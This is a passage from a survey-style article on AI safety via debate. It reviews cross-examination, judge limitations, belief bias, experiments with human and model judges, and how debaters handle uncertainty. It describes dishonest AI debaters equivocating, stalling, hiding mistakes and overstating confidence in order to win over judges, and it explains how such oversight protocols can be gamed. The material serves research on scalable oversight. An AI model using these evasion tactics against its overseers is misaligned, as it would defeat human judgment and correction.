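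The other version, untested when published, uses teams of two. Bob can accuse Alice of changing her meaning. Alice's partner, who has seen the debate only up to the original statement, then answers the same question as Alice. Bob's partner sees both answers and guesses which came from Alice's partner. If the guess is correct, Bob's team wins the debate. A commenter pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so a team that expects to win less than half the time should make the accusation whether or not it is true.

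AI debaters can be copied exactly, which removes that difficulty but leaves others. Bob's strategy relies on knowing how Alice's copies will answer. Barnes and colleagues assume that he does, because the two debaters are copies of each other and know the same things. Another commenter doubted this, arguing that two copies racing to solve separate puzzles would each concentrate on their own and know little about the other's. Someone replied that the debaters would share their activations as well as the network, but was fairly uncertain about how this would work.

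Barnes and colleagues also suspect that the game has no equilibrium. The rule rewards a debater for being unpredictable to its opponent and predictable to its own copies, but the opponent is a copy too. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of one another and teammates lose unless they choose the same move. If a team's move is predictable, the other team beats it. If the teammates choose at random, they differ two times out of three. This is a serious problem because the proposal relies on honesty emerging at an equilibrium. The problem is worse for a debater with something to conceal than for an honest one, which has less need to be unpredictable, but training could still become unstable before it reaches honest play.

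An opponent who can choose which answer to quote can also hurt an honest debater. If the honest debater's copies make a mistake once in a hundred answers, an opponent who asks ten times has an almost 10% chance of getting a mistake to quote. Barnes and colleagues tell judges to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest and to treat compelling evidence of a lie as decisive, so a single mistake could lose the debate. A commenter noted a similar weakness in the team version, where an opponent could ask something so obscure and irrelevant that two honest people would answer it differently.

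Some concepts may be too complicated to pin down with one question. Barnes and colleagues hope the rule still works for these, because a debater would eventually have to commit to specific claims to advance an argument. They call this reasoning "hand-wavy" and think a debater might defeat the rule with some mixture of evasion and inconsistency.

The original question can also be vague. One commenter gave the example of whether viruses are alive. People came to understand the complications and stopped insisting on a yes or no. That is not an option when the question is whether it is right to do A or B and somebody has to choose. Cross-examination can settle what a debater meant by asking an earlier copy of the debater. A member of the team was less sure how to define the original question, since its meaning would have to depend on how the person who asked it would clarify it.

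The same team later found that some false arguments contain a flaw that neither debater can locate, even when both must commit to what their words mean.

### Later protocols and experiments

Google DeepMind researchers still included a simpler form of the 2019 rule in their plans in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), crediting Barnes and Christiano. In their version, a debater can at any point erase the opponent's memory of the current context, ask it to commit to whether a proposition is true, and bring the answer back into the debate.

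*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a protocol with cross-examination that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2024. One debater, Alice, claims that a long computation, some of whose steps call on human judgment, will probably end in "yes". At each step she states the probability that the next bit is 1. The bit then depends on a random number, and each debater obtains half of it from an independent copy of the other. The other debater, Bob, can stop the debate at any step and say that her estimate is wrong. The judge then samples that step many times and rules against Alice if her estimate is off by more than a set tolerance. If Bob never stops the debate, the last bit decides the outcome.

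Holland and colleagues show that this leaves Alice some freedom even when the verdict is correct. She can shade her estimates within the tolerance, and the judge can learn something from the pattern of shading that was not part of the question. Each round reveals little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose letting the cross-examiner check a run of rounds together for a persistent slant, which makes more work for the judge. The result is mathematical, with no experiment on AI systems. Alice's freedom here differs from equivocation because every estimate keeps one meaning, but a debater whose meaning is fixed can still choose among the true or nearly true things it could say.

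According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), cross-examination penalizes debaters for inconsistency between claims at the same level of an argument, but prover-estimator debate, a later protocol, does not. In prover-estimator debate, one system breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. Its designers developed it to deal with arguments whose flaws neither side can find, so a developer who chooses it for that reason may need another protection against shifting meanings.

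Experiments have mostly used simpler formats. According to the safety case sketch, most of those before mid-2025 relied on one reading-comprehension test and debates that went only a few levels deep. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges could question either of two GPT-4o debaters in each of three rounds. This resembles cross-examination but lacks its essential feature, because the debater who answers has seen the whole debate and can choose the meaning that suits it. The 2026 training experiments at Google DeepMind used a proposer, a critic and sometimes a rebuttal. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also distinguishes its practical format from the theoretical protocols.

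None of these experiments tested cross-examination, and a direct test on language models is hard to find. Such a test would not require the substitutes for earlier copies that Barnes and colleagues needed with human debaters, because an earlier copy of a language model is the same model with a shorter transcript. Researchers could give dishonest debaters ambiguous arguments to defend and compare how often they win with and without cross-examination.

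## Judges who cannot follow or will not accept a true argument

Even when every word keeps one meaning, an honest debater can lose to a judge who doesn't know enough to recognise a true argument, or who already believes the opposite. A judge with no relevant knowledge can only guess, so true and false answers win about equally often and the debaters learn little. But if the judge leans towards a false answer, that answer wins more often than not, and training teaches both debaters to give it.

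### Facts and inferences the judge cannot check

Vaniver's tortoiseshell cat showed that a judge who knows little about coats can't tell a true rule about them from an invented one. In another round of the cat-or-dog game, Vaniver was the judge, and the debaters agreed on the animal's colouring. Only dogs have that colouring, which the player arguing for a cat probably didn't know. This gave Vaniver strong evidence for a dog, which a less informed judge would have missed.

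A judge can look up a fact about coats, but Vaniver also gave a harder example, about a drug. One debater says that it lengthens life by clearing worn-out cells, and the other says that it shortens life because so many cells die at once. Both may accept every measurement of which cells die and how fast, yet disagree about what the measurements mean for the patient. No single observation can settle that the way one pixel can settle a dispute about colour. Vaniver thought the judge might need as much expertise as the debaters, but such a judge would have little need for the debate.

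Irving and colleagues note in Section 5.3 of the 2018 paper that a debate follows one line of argument, while many conclusions rest on several kinds of evidence together. They suggest that one debater summarise the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. This works when the parts combine by a simple operation such as addition. If Alice says that a plan saves $20, $30 and $50 on three items, Bob can show that one figure is wrong and the judge can correct the total. It is less clear what to do when one piece of evidence changes the weight of another. For example, the benefit of killing old cells might depend on how well the patient's body disposes of them.

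An argument may also rely on a concept the judge can't grasp or a way of reasoning the judge has never seen. Someone who doesn't understand probability can't tell whether a debater has combined uncertain evidence properly. Irving and colleagues think that advanced systems might use methods that are just as unfamiliar to everyone. A debater would then have to convince the judge that the method is sound before using it, which might be impossible.

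In formal reasoning, a judge may be able to check a step without understanding its words. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof that runs to thousands of pages. Alice says that Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 is the first mistake, and Bob answers that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They keep narrowing the dispute until it concerns one inference, which may come from category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics:

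1. A certain forgetful functor has the free functor from sets to groups as its left adjoint.
2. That forgetful functor is unique.
3. The left adjoint of any functor is unique.
4. So the free functor from sets to groups is unique.

If both debaters accept the first three statements and Alice rejects the fourth, a judge who has never heard of a functor can still see that she is wrong. The argument has the same form as saying that if a town's bell-ringer is the mayor's eldest child, the town has one mayor, and nobody has two eldest children, then the town has one bell-ringer. Alice can't go back and dispute an earlier step, because by naming the first mistake she accepted everything before it.

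Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy, and asked whether a debater could include a statement that looks logical but hides a flaw. The example itself has this problem. Mathematicians call left adjoints unique "up to isomorphism", meaning that there can be several as long as they have the same structure. The conclusion is true in that sense but false if "unique" means that exactly one exists. A judge who checks only the argument's form has no reason to suspect that the word is technical, so one of the debaters has to point it out.

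Long debates cause trouble for judges even when each step is easy. Irving and colleagues consider a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can understand only three neighbouring statements at a time. In theory that is enough to decide the winner, just as an amateur can judge a game of Go by checking that each move is legal and counting the final score. But people who judge this way may make more mistakes.

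### A judge who already believes the false answer

Section 5.1 of the paper is about whether Bob can win if Alice opens with a false statement that the judge already believes. People are prone to belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument whose conclusion they already believe, whether or not the argument is valid. For example, someone who knows that roses are flowers may accept the argument that all flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers, even though the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

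Belief bias is harder to correct because a debate follows a single line of argument. Bob's case may rest on premises that he and Alice accept but the judge doesn't. Alice has no reason to dispute them, so Bob never defends them, and the judge may reject his case for a reason neither debater knows about.

The complexity-theory argument suggests that above some level of ability, a judge no longer limits what debate can settle, but nobody knew whether people were above that level. In a talk at EA Global London in 2018, Askell hypothesized that debate amplifies whatever the judge brings to it. A judge who dislikes being biased will correct a bias when a debater points it out, and the better verdicts then train debaters to point out more biases. If appeals to the judge's worst instincts win, debaters learn to make those instead. In their 2019 article, Irving and Askell call the idea of a threshold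 of ability an intuition that could easily be wrong, because the threshold might vary so much between questions that even good judges would fall short on many of them.

Debate might help judges notice their own biases. In one experiment, researchers answered real job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, giving otherwise identical ones either white-sounding or Black-sounding names. Those with white-sounding names received significantly more replies. Irving asked the Future of Life Institute to imagine a group that assesses applicants with this bias and doesn't know it. If the group breaks the question into smaller ones by itself, it may never ask whether the name affected its decision, but a debater trying to win has a reason to raise that question.

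The 2018 paper proposes several remedies for poor judging. Developers could take the majority vote of several judges, or find the people who judge best and give them more weight. Psychologists had partly predicted belief bias from tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness. Better instructions might also help, since people scored higher on science tests when the wording asked for knowledge rather than belief. The evidence on judging conditions was mixed. Two studies found that time pressure influences belief bias, and a third did not. Another found that strong negative emotions reduce it. Developers could also train judges, or find out which questions people judge badly and not rely on their verdicts on those questions.

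The debaters will also try to influence the judge's biases, because their reward depends on the verdict. Irving and colleagues expect this to help if reducing a bias is easier than strengthening it, and to do harm otherwise.

Majority voting can also make judgments less accurate, as Irving and Askell pointed out. Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that judges make independent errors and are all equally likely to be right. If each judge is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% and 2% of the time, respectively. A popular misconception can make each judge less than 50% likely to be right, and their errors are not independent either, because people who share a misconception tend to make the same mistake.

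### Objections about circularity

Procaccia objected in MIT Technology Review that debaters need to understand human values before they can debate them. The objection is weaker if AI systems can gain that understanding before debate training starts. Irving and Askell describe how a system can learn patterns about the world from books and the internet, then learn from human judgments which of those patterns are good. It could know a great deal about human values before anyone has trained it to serve them. The objection still has some force when the judge's own values are confused or prejudiced, because the debater then learns the same flaws from the verdicts.

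The circular problem that Irving described to the Future of Life Institute is harder to solve. If the judge model must reach human level before debate can work, developers can't use debate to align it. Irving called this a "bootstrapping issue" and thought it also affected some related methods.

He replied that judging may not be that hard, because checking whether one statement is consistent with the next takes less ability than carrying out a long process of reasoning. The 2018 paper makes the same assumption when it proposes judge models that are weaker than the debaters and learn from less data. The reply is most convincing when a dispute ends in something like a line of algebra. In the drug example, the judge must finally decide what a rise in cell death means for a patient, which takes much of an expert's knowledge.

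### Debates with people in every role

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell proposed testing how well people judge by holding debates in which people play all the parts. Two experts in a subject debate, one of whom must lie, and a layperson judges. The subject could be physics or law, but also football or local customs.

Such an experiment succeeds if the honest debater beats the best available lie. Honest experts might usually win only because their opponents have practised only telling the truth and lie badly. The researchers would therefore have to train the debaters, or keep the ones who win most often, and even then they couldn't rule out a better way of lying.

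The choice of question matters as much. The experimenters must know the right answer, and a wrong answer must be plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge, but the judge must be able to check some facts. A debate about a coin toss that only the debaters saw would be useless. The full proof must be too long for the debate, or the honest debater could write it out. The liar's tone of voice or hesitation must not reveal the lie, because an AI system might not show such signs. Irving and Askell admitted that some of these requirements conflict. Questions with certain answers are often too easy, and it is hard to say which answer is right on contested questions that test ethical biases.

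In "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell worried most that an experiment would make debate look reliable when it isn't. They expected comparisons between debate formats to carry over to future systems more easily than findings about how well any format works in absolute terms. They also hoped to find "superjudges", like the amateurs in Philip Tetlock's research who forecast world events better than many professionals. But aligning a very advanced system might take verdicts from tens of thousands of people, so the ability of ordinary judges matters too.

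### Judges who have not read the story

The first larger tests used reading comprehension. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people who knew a long text to write one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Seeing both arguments did not make judges who had not read the whole text more accurate. The group's *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still did about as well without arguments as with them.

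Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had more success with science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. They chose questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but all readers got right with unlimited time. They also dropped questions that a sentence or two of the story could answer, so that a single quotation would not end the debate. Judges who heard two human debaters were more accurate than judges who heard one human consultant (p = 0.04). According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' errors with a consultant arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, and beating such an adviser is an easier test than the one Parrish and colleagues used in 2022, when they compared arguments with no arguments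 at all.

Khan and colleagues used the same kind of hidden story in their larger experiment with language models in 2024. Only the debaters can read the story, but they can easily share this advantage with the judge by quoting the relevant passage. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that the benefit of debate shrinks when the judge can see the text too. They infer that part of the benefit came from finding evidence rather than from checking arguments better.

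Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and others tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic problems in which the debaters had no information hidden from the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results as showing that debate was little better than having the judge answer alone, and could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. These tests are closer to what debate is for than tests in which the judge hasn't read a story, because a judge of a difficult proof may have every fact and still be unable to follow the reasoning.

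### Judges with strong prior beliefs

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical masks. The judges answered once on their own, and again after a debate between two GPT-4o debaters or a session with one GPT-4o consultant. The table shows how often they were right.

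| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate made both mainstream judges and sceptics about seven points more accurate. The improvements given in the abstract, 15.2% for mainstream judges and 4.7% for sceptics, are the final gaps between debate and consultancy. The gap for mainstream judges is large mainly because the consultant misled them, and the gap for sceptics is not statistically significant.

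Before any help, the sceptics were almost as accurate as the mainstream judges, so their general views had not misled them much on these particular claims. The comparison between the groups is therefore weak evidence about belief bias. The judges who changed their minds provide better evidence. In this experiment, Bob won over some judges who firmly believed Alice's falsehood, but failed with most of them. Among judges who started with a wrong answer and at least 70% confidence, one third switched to the right answer after a debate, compared with 61.5% of those whose confidence was 40% or less. When confident judges started with the right answer, the debate talked 13.1% of them out of it.

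Carro and colleagues chose questions on which a false general belief should mislead the judge. They picked ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, and wrote a true and a false general belief about each, along with more specific claims. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will readily accept that American policy in the 1970s supported exploratory research, and doubt that it restricted an existing market. About half of the judges in each condition started with the false general belief. Each judge read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, in which each side made three statements of at most 100 words.

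Judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% of the time afterwards. With a consultant, their accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The improvement from debate is substantial, but the final figure is only about eight points above chance. After the debate, the researchers also asked some judges about a different claim on the same topic, to see whether the correction carried over. These judges were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. The researchers wrote the claims themselves, and no subject experts checked them.

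The same experiment tested some of the remedies from 2018. When groups of judges voted after the debate, the majority was right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Individual judges in roughly the same pool were right about 61% of the time, so most of the improvement came from the debate and little from the voting. Discussion among the judges did not help either, as accuracy was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after. Confidence was more informative, since the 27.6% of verdicts that judges gave with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75.0% of the time. That lends some support to relying only on verdicts about which people are sure, although a quarter of those were wrong.

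Voting should help even less when the judges are copies of one model. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated the correlation between the errors of such copies, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means the copies always fail together. For copies of the Qwen3 models, it was between 0.94 and 0.97 on one test. A panel of *n* judges whose errors have correlation *ρ* is worth about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges, so eleven copies with a correlation of 0.95 are worth about 1.05. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

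### Weak models as judges

If Irving's reply to the bootstrapping problem is right, a fairly weak model can judge strong debaters by checking one step at a time. Elasky and colleagues tested something close to this in 2026 on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, with nothing hidden from the judge. A strong model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to its performance on right and wrong answers.

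Adding the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers, and made no difference in the other two. In the three that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to verify. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the objections. These judges also made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did check. Judges can therefore fail to check a step that is easy to check, which weakens Irving's reply.

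Some of the successful judges may have relied more on the critic than on their own checking. In the stronger pairing of Qwen models, the judge's recall, the share of cases it catches, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. The questions the critic got wrong were probably harder, which explains some of the drop, but the researchers suspected that the judge was often approving whatever the critic said. A commenter also objected that the critic could agree with the proposer, which made the set-up more like a grader with an assistant than a debate between opponents.

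Very weak judges may do better when advisers cooperate instead of debating. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a format in which two advisers work through their disagreement step by step until they agree. This format beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge, but debate did better by 3.7% and 2.8% with two stronger judges. Advisers who cooperate can also agree on something false.

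Debate can also strengthen a model judge's false beliefs. Carro and colleagues instructed some models to hold false general beliefs and others to hold true ones. After reading the debates, copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with false beliefs were right 8.1% of the time, down from 13.1%, while copies with true beliefs improved from 91.4% to 93.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro with false beliefs improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, so the effect depends on the model. It may also depend on the judges' instructions, which were to answer from the assigned viewpoint but revise it if the debate gave strong reasons.

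The judge model in the 2018 proposal has to predict what people would decide, and a model can judge claims accurately without doing that well. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges and had it judge the same claims after debates. When the debaters also knew these details, the model was right 78.5% of the time and the people 70.1%. Models given these details agreed with the people they were imitating on only 66.1% of verdicts, when guessing would have produced about 50%. Debaters trained against such a model would learn what convinces the model, which may not be what convinces people. The proposal would train the judge model on many human verdicts instead of giving it a description of a person, and that might predict people better.

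## Debaters who do not know the answer

The discussion so far has assumed that the honest debater knows the truth and only has to convey it to the judge. But people need debate most on questions that nobody has answered, where the debaters may be unsure too. In both toy games of 2018, the debaters saw the whole image and the experimenters decided who would argue for the right label, so neither game covered this case.

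Irving and colleagues deliberately gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. They wanted to study the supervision of systems more capable than people, but few such systems existed, so they used greater knowledge as a substitute for better reasoning. Later researchers mostly did the same. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, it is hard to devise repeatable tests of debate. In the common test that hides a story from the judge, the debaters can look up the answer, which an AI system could not do if it had to say whether a new drug will shorten people's lives.

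### An ambiguous drawing

Vaniver raised this problem in May 2018 with a cat-or-dog game that other people in the same office had played using a drawing instead of a photograph. One player thought the drawing showed a cat and the other a dog. Through a mix-up, both also believed they had the liar's role, so each argued against their own view.

The drawing had features of both a cat and a dog. The huge round pupils suggested a dog, while the pink triangular nose and pointed ears suggested a cat. The fur looked more like a dog's, but it might have been a cat's fur clumped together by water. Revealing a pixel could not help, because the players agreed about the pixels and disagreed about what features like the pointed ears meant. Vaniver noted that if both had argued for what they believed, they would still have disagreed, but neither would have been lying. Vaniver worried that debate would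 work much less well under genuine uncertainty, which is where people would most want to use it.

Debaters can be unsure for different reasons, and a good debate should end differently depending on the reason. The evidence may be indecisive. For example, if an artist drew something halfway between a cat and a dog, the best answer is that the drawing doesn't show which animal it is.

In other cases the evidence is good enough, but the debaters reason from it differently. Vaniver pointed out that two image classifiers may label the same picture differently because each has its own random errors from training. One AI system may also contain several models of human physiology, only some of which favour a drug. Vaniver expected debate to be good at showing people where such models disagree, but thought it highly unlikely that anything like checking a single pixel would then resolve the disagreement.

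Finally, both debaters may miss the correct answer. Suppose a drug harms people with a rare gene and both debaters have overlooked this. Both say the drug is safe, so the judge hears only the wrong answer. Self-play makes this more likely, because two copies of one network have the same gaps in their knowledge. The zero-sum rule rewards a debater for noticing such a gap, but the debater may be unable to notice it.

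### Winning by admitting ignorance

The main reply is in Section 4.1 of the 2018 paper. Irving and colleagues don't expect debate to answer every question, because the debaters may not know the answer or the debate may take too long. They fear that such questions would produce wrong answers that nobody could tell from true ones. They therefore want the judge to reward a debater for admitting ignorance, which means claiming that the question can't be settled in this debate.

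A debater who says "I don't know" has to defend that claim. If saying it were enough to win, debaters would say it about everything. In the vacation example, Alice could argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare with confidence. If Bob answers that Bali is cheaper, Alice replies that Alaska has better hiking, and the judge can't weigh cost against hiking, her claim stands. Bob defeats it if he can name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets in this way. Worley doubted much of the proposal but thought this part of the paper did "a great job" and matched how people handle ignorance in their own debates.

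Irving and colleagues also show how a debater could prove ignorance in a simple game. Two players, Max and Min, take turns until the game ends on a number, which Max wants to be high and Min wants to be low. The debate is about whether optimal play leads to a number no higher than 4, and it allows only two moves, one by Max and then one by Min. The example uses two versions of the game that differ in a single number.

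| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| If Max goes left | Min picks 7 or 2 | Min picks 7 or 2 |
| If Max goes right | Min picks 4, or lets Max pick 5 or 1 | Min picks 10, or lets Max pick 5 or 1 |
| Result of optimal play | 4 | 5 |
| What two moves can show | The result is at most 4 | The question is still open |

In the first version, Min can answer a move to the left with 2 and a move to the right with 4, which ends the game within two moves on a number no higher than 4. Min never has to take the longer path, on which Max would choose between 5 and 1. Anyone who claims that the question is too deep for a two-move debate therefore loses.

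In the second version, Max goes right. Min can end the game there only by taking 10, which is above 4, so Min lets the game continue and the debate runs out of moves. Max has shown that the result depends on a move the debate can't reach. The true result is 5, but two moves are not enough to prove that either.

The same method works for longer games. If Alice claims that a game would take more than 100 moves to settle, she and Bob play it, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. Bob refutes her by winning within 100 moves, and if he can't, she has proved her claim. Showing that very long games are possible wouldn't prove it. Mathematicians have constructed artificial games of Go that last more than 10<sup>47</sup> moves, but professional games rarely go beyond 400.

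Max can make this proof work without knowing the numbers 5 and 1, so debaters who haven't worked out the answer can use it too. But if a short argument exists and neither debater has found it, Alice can claim ignorance and win when she shouldn't, because Bob can't refute her. This does little harm, since the user learns only that these debaters could not settle the question. Discussing judges who can't follow a debate, Irving and colleagues write that honest ignorance is fine but successful lies could be disastrous.

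The bigger difficulty is that a losing debater has a reason to stall. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) presents a mathematical model of debate and lists this incentive among the features of practical debates that the model captures. In a board game, a player can delay only by making legal moves that the opponent can't overcome. In ordinary language, a debater can dodge a question or ask another one, as dishonest debaters did in OpenAI's 2019 experiments. The judge may then mistake a lack of progress for proof that no progress is possible.

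### Too much ignorance and too little

Irving and colleagues concede that the balance between answering and admitting ignorance is hard to strike, and that developers could measure only some of the failures. If optimal play is to argue that nobody can know anything for certain, debate is useless, but developers will notice because the debaters keep admitting ignorance. It is harder to notice when Alice gives a confident answer where she should have admitted ignorance, and the judge sides with her even after Bob points this out, because the debate still ends with an answer and a winner.

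Suppose that neither debater knows which of two answers is true, and each defends a different one. Each wins half the time, so a debater that admits ignorance does better only if the judge sides with it in more than half of these debates. If people like to be given answers and accept a justified admission only 40% of the time, the debaters will learn to guess. They will learn to give up on questions they could have answered if people accept unjustified admissions 60% of the time. Judges therefore have to be right more often than not about whether a debate can settle a question, as well as about the answer.

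### Defending a probability

"I don't know" is a poor answer from a debater that is 80% sure. Replying to Vaniver, Wei Dai took the paper to mean that unsure debaters should give probabilities and support them with probabilistic arguments. The paper covers this only briefly. When an argument combines several weak pieces of evidence, Irving and colleagues suggest that each debater state its confidence in every point, so that the opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They also write that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, and that only experiments can show whether such debates work. Wei Dai complained that this was too little to give a good idea of what the debates would look like.

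In an example based on Vaniver's drawing, with invented numbers, the debaters start from even odds and state how strongly each feature favours one animal. A factor of 3 for a cat means the feature is three times as common in drawings of cats as in drawings of dogs.

| Feature | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Pink triangular nose | 3 for a cat | 3 for a cat |
| Pointed ears | 2 for a cat | No evidence |
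| Round pupils | 2 for a dog | 2 for a dog |
| Style of the fur | 1.5 for a dog | 1.5 for a dog |
| Odds of cat to dog | 2 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Probability of a cat | 67% | 50% |

The debaters now disagree only about the ears. A count of pointed ears in a large collection of drawings could settle that, though no pixel can. The judge still has to understand why the factors multiply, and that they multiply only if the features are independent. They may not be, since an artist who likes cute animals might give a dog both round pupils and a small pink nose. Wei Dai also noted that even a well-calibrated debater will sometimes be overconfident, and that its opponent can choose to attack those estimates.

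Rewarding the debater who gives the more accurate probability can also lead both debaters to overstate their confidence. Suppose both believe there is a 60% chance that an animal is a cat, and whoever comes closer to the truth wins. If Bob says 60%, Alice can say 61% and win whenever the animal is a cat, which is 60% of the time. Bob should then say 62%, and so on until both claim to be certain.

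A graded score avoids this. Irving gave the Future of Life Institute an example in 2019, in which a debater states the average height of a person and loses points according to the squared difference from the height of somebody picked at random. The best claim is then the true average. The same rule works for probabilities. Let *a* be Alice's probability of a cat and *b* Bob's, and let *o* be 1 if the animal is a cat and 0 if it is a dog. Alice scores

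(*b* − *o*)² − (*a* − *o*)²

and Bob scores the negative of that. The game stays zero-sum, and Alice's expected score is highest when *a* is the probability she really believes. If both believe 60% and Bob says so, Alice loses 0.16 points on average by claiming certainty.

This rule also rewards knowledge that a debater can't put into an argument. Irving's example was a system that has studied past weather and senses that it will rain tomorrow. Tomorrow's weather will show whether the system was right, but for many of the questions debate is meant to help with, nobody will learn the answer in time to score the debaters. The judge then has to estimate the answer, and a debater can again gain by sounding more certain than it is. Irving said he and his colleagues had some ideas for bringing statistical intuition into debate but had not resolved the problem.

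More recent protocols use probabilities, and the one that *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* relies on works only if small changes in the probabilities of the supporting claims don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. Suppose a conclusion requires 20 independent claims to be true. Its probability is 67% if each claim has a probability of 98%, but 44% if each has a probability of 96%. Debaters that can't tell 98% from 96% therefore can't tell whether the conclusion is more likely true than false, and the protocol offers no guarantee for such an argument.

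### A debater that finds a better answer

A debater may also learn something during the debate. In the vacation example, Bob's case for Bali might make Alice realise that Hawaii would be better than either place, but she loses if she says so. Worley objected that Bob wins but both debaters in an important sense lose, because the rules forbid switching to the better answer that one of them has found. Worley blamed the zero-sum rule and the requirement that debaters choose their answers before hearing the arguments. Debate then picks winners and discourages lying, but doesn't move the debaters towards better answers. Wei Dai likewise asked Irving and colleagues what should happen if a debater honestly changes its mind after more thought or after hearing a point it had not considered.

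Worley preferred a process called dialectic, in which a single system does all the arguing.

1. The system proposes an answer, the thesis, and gives statements in support of it, up to a fixed limit.
2. It negates the thesis to get the antithesis, and supports that in the same way.
3. It proposes a synthesis, which all these statements together support better than they support the thesis or the antithesis.
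4. The synthesis becomes the new thesis, and the process repeats up to a limit.

At first, an outside judge, probably a person, would assess the support, and the system would eventually do this itself. Worley had no general solution for cases where the process fails to settle on an answer, and had not yet published a full proposal.

In this process Alice could offer Hawaii as the synthesis. But the judge would have to weigh all the statements on both sides, while in debate the judge only has to follow a single line of argument. The process also has no opponent who gains by exposing a weak synthesis. If training rewards the system for the judge's approval, the system has an incentive to choose statements that make its synthesis look good.

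Irving and colleagues admit that their rule is unnatural for a human discussion, in which both sides learn from each other. They reply that they are interested in the end of training, when both debaters are supposed to be using the best arguments available. A debater that opens with Alaska loses to Bali, and one that opens with Bali in a later debate loses to Hawaii. Over many debates, the system learns to open with an answer that nothing beats. Irving also suggested to the Future of Life Institute that the system could play 1,000 debates on a new question before answering it, as a Go program plays out many games before choosing a move.

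The reply is convincing for an ideal debater, but no real system will play perfectly. Irving and colleagues hope that near-optimal debaters will sometimes miss arguments without trying to mislead anyone, but call this "far from a solid argument". On a hard new question, a debater that notices its own mistake midway would still have a reason to hide it, so the rule could make an honest debater dishonest.

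Dropping the rule against changing answers would help liars. In the digit experiment, the liar did much better when it could change its false digit. A judge who lets Alice change her answer from Alaska to Hawaii has to let a liar change its answer too.

The 2018 paper describes a variant that might help, in which a separate agent makes each statement and the judge compares Alice's and Bob's statements at every step. The agent that speaks for Alice at step 7 then has no motive to defend a mistake made at step 2. But judging a statement in the middle of a debate may be much harder than judging the whole debate, and training many agents at once is harder than training two players in a zero-sum game. A simpler remedy would be to hold a new debate with Hawaii as one of the opening answers. Worley accepted that debate might be useful inside some larger process that lets the debaters change their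 answers.

### Questions that cannot wait

When a debater admits it doesn't know, the user is left without an answer. Irving thought this acceptable for the largest ethical questions. He told the Future of Life Institute that if debate works for a broad class of tasks but can't settle what humanity should do in the long run, people can put that question aside, get through the risky period in which advanced AI arrives, and take their time afterwards. He would not trust, for example, a process that led to the conclusion that people should lock in their present values because those values are so good.

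Irving called this a very strong assumption about the world, though he believed it. It fails for a driver with no brakes who must steer left or right around an obstacle and can't stop to think. His interviewer, Lucas Perry, added that the assumption holds only if people coordinate and have no incentive to go ahead with whatever they think best, and Irving agreed. The 2018 paper relies on the same assumption when it considers whether debate might produce weaker systems than other training methods. Irving and colleagues answer that waiting for strong systems trained by debate would still secure most of the benefits, as long as the delay is acceptable.

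Some urgent questions can be decided without waiting, because a person who doesn't know the facts can still have good reasons for a decision. A driver may not know which side of an obstacle is clear, but debaters could still argue about which side is more likely to be. If nobody knows whether a drug shortens lives, that may be a good reason to test it on a few volunteers first. Waiting does the most harm when a rival can act sooner or knows more.

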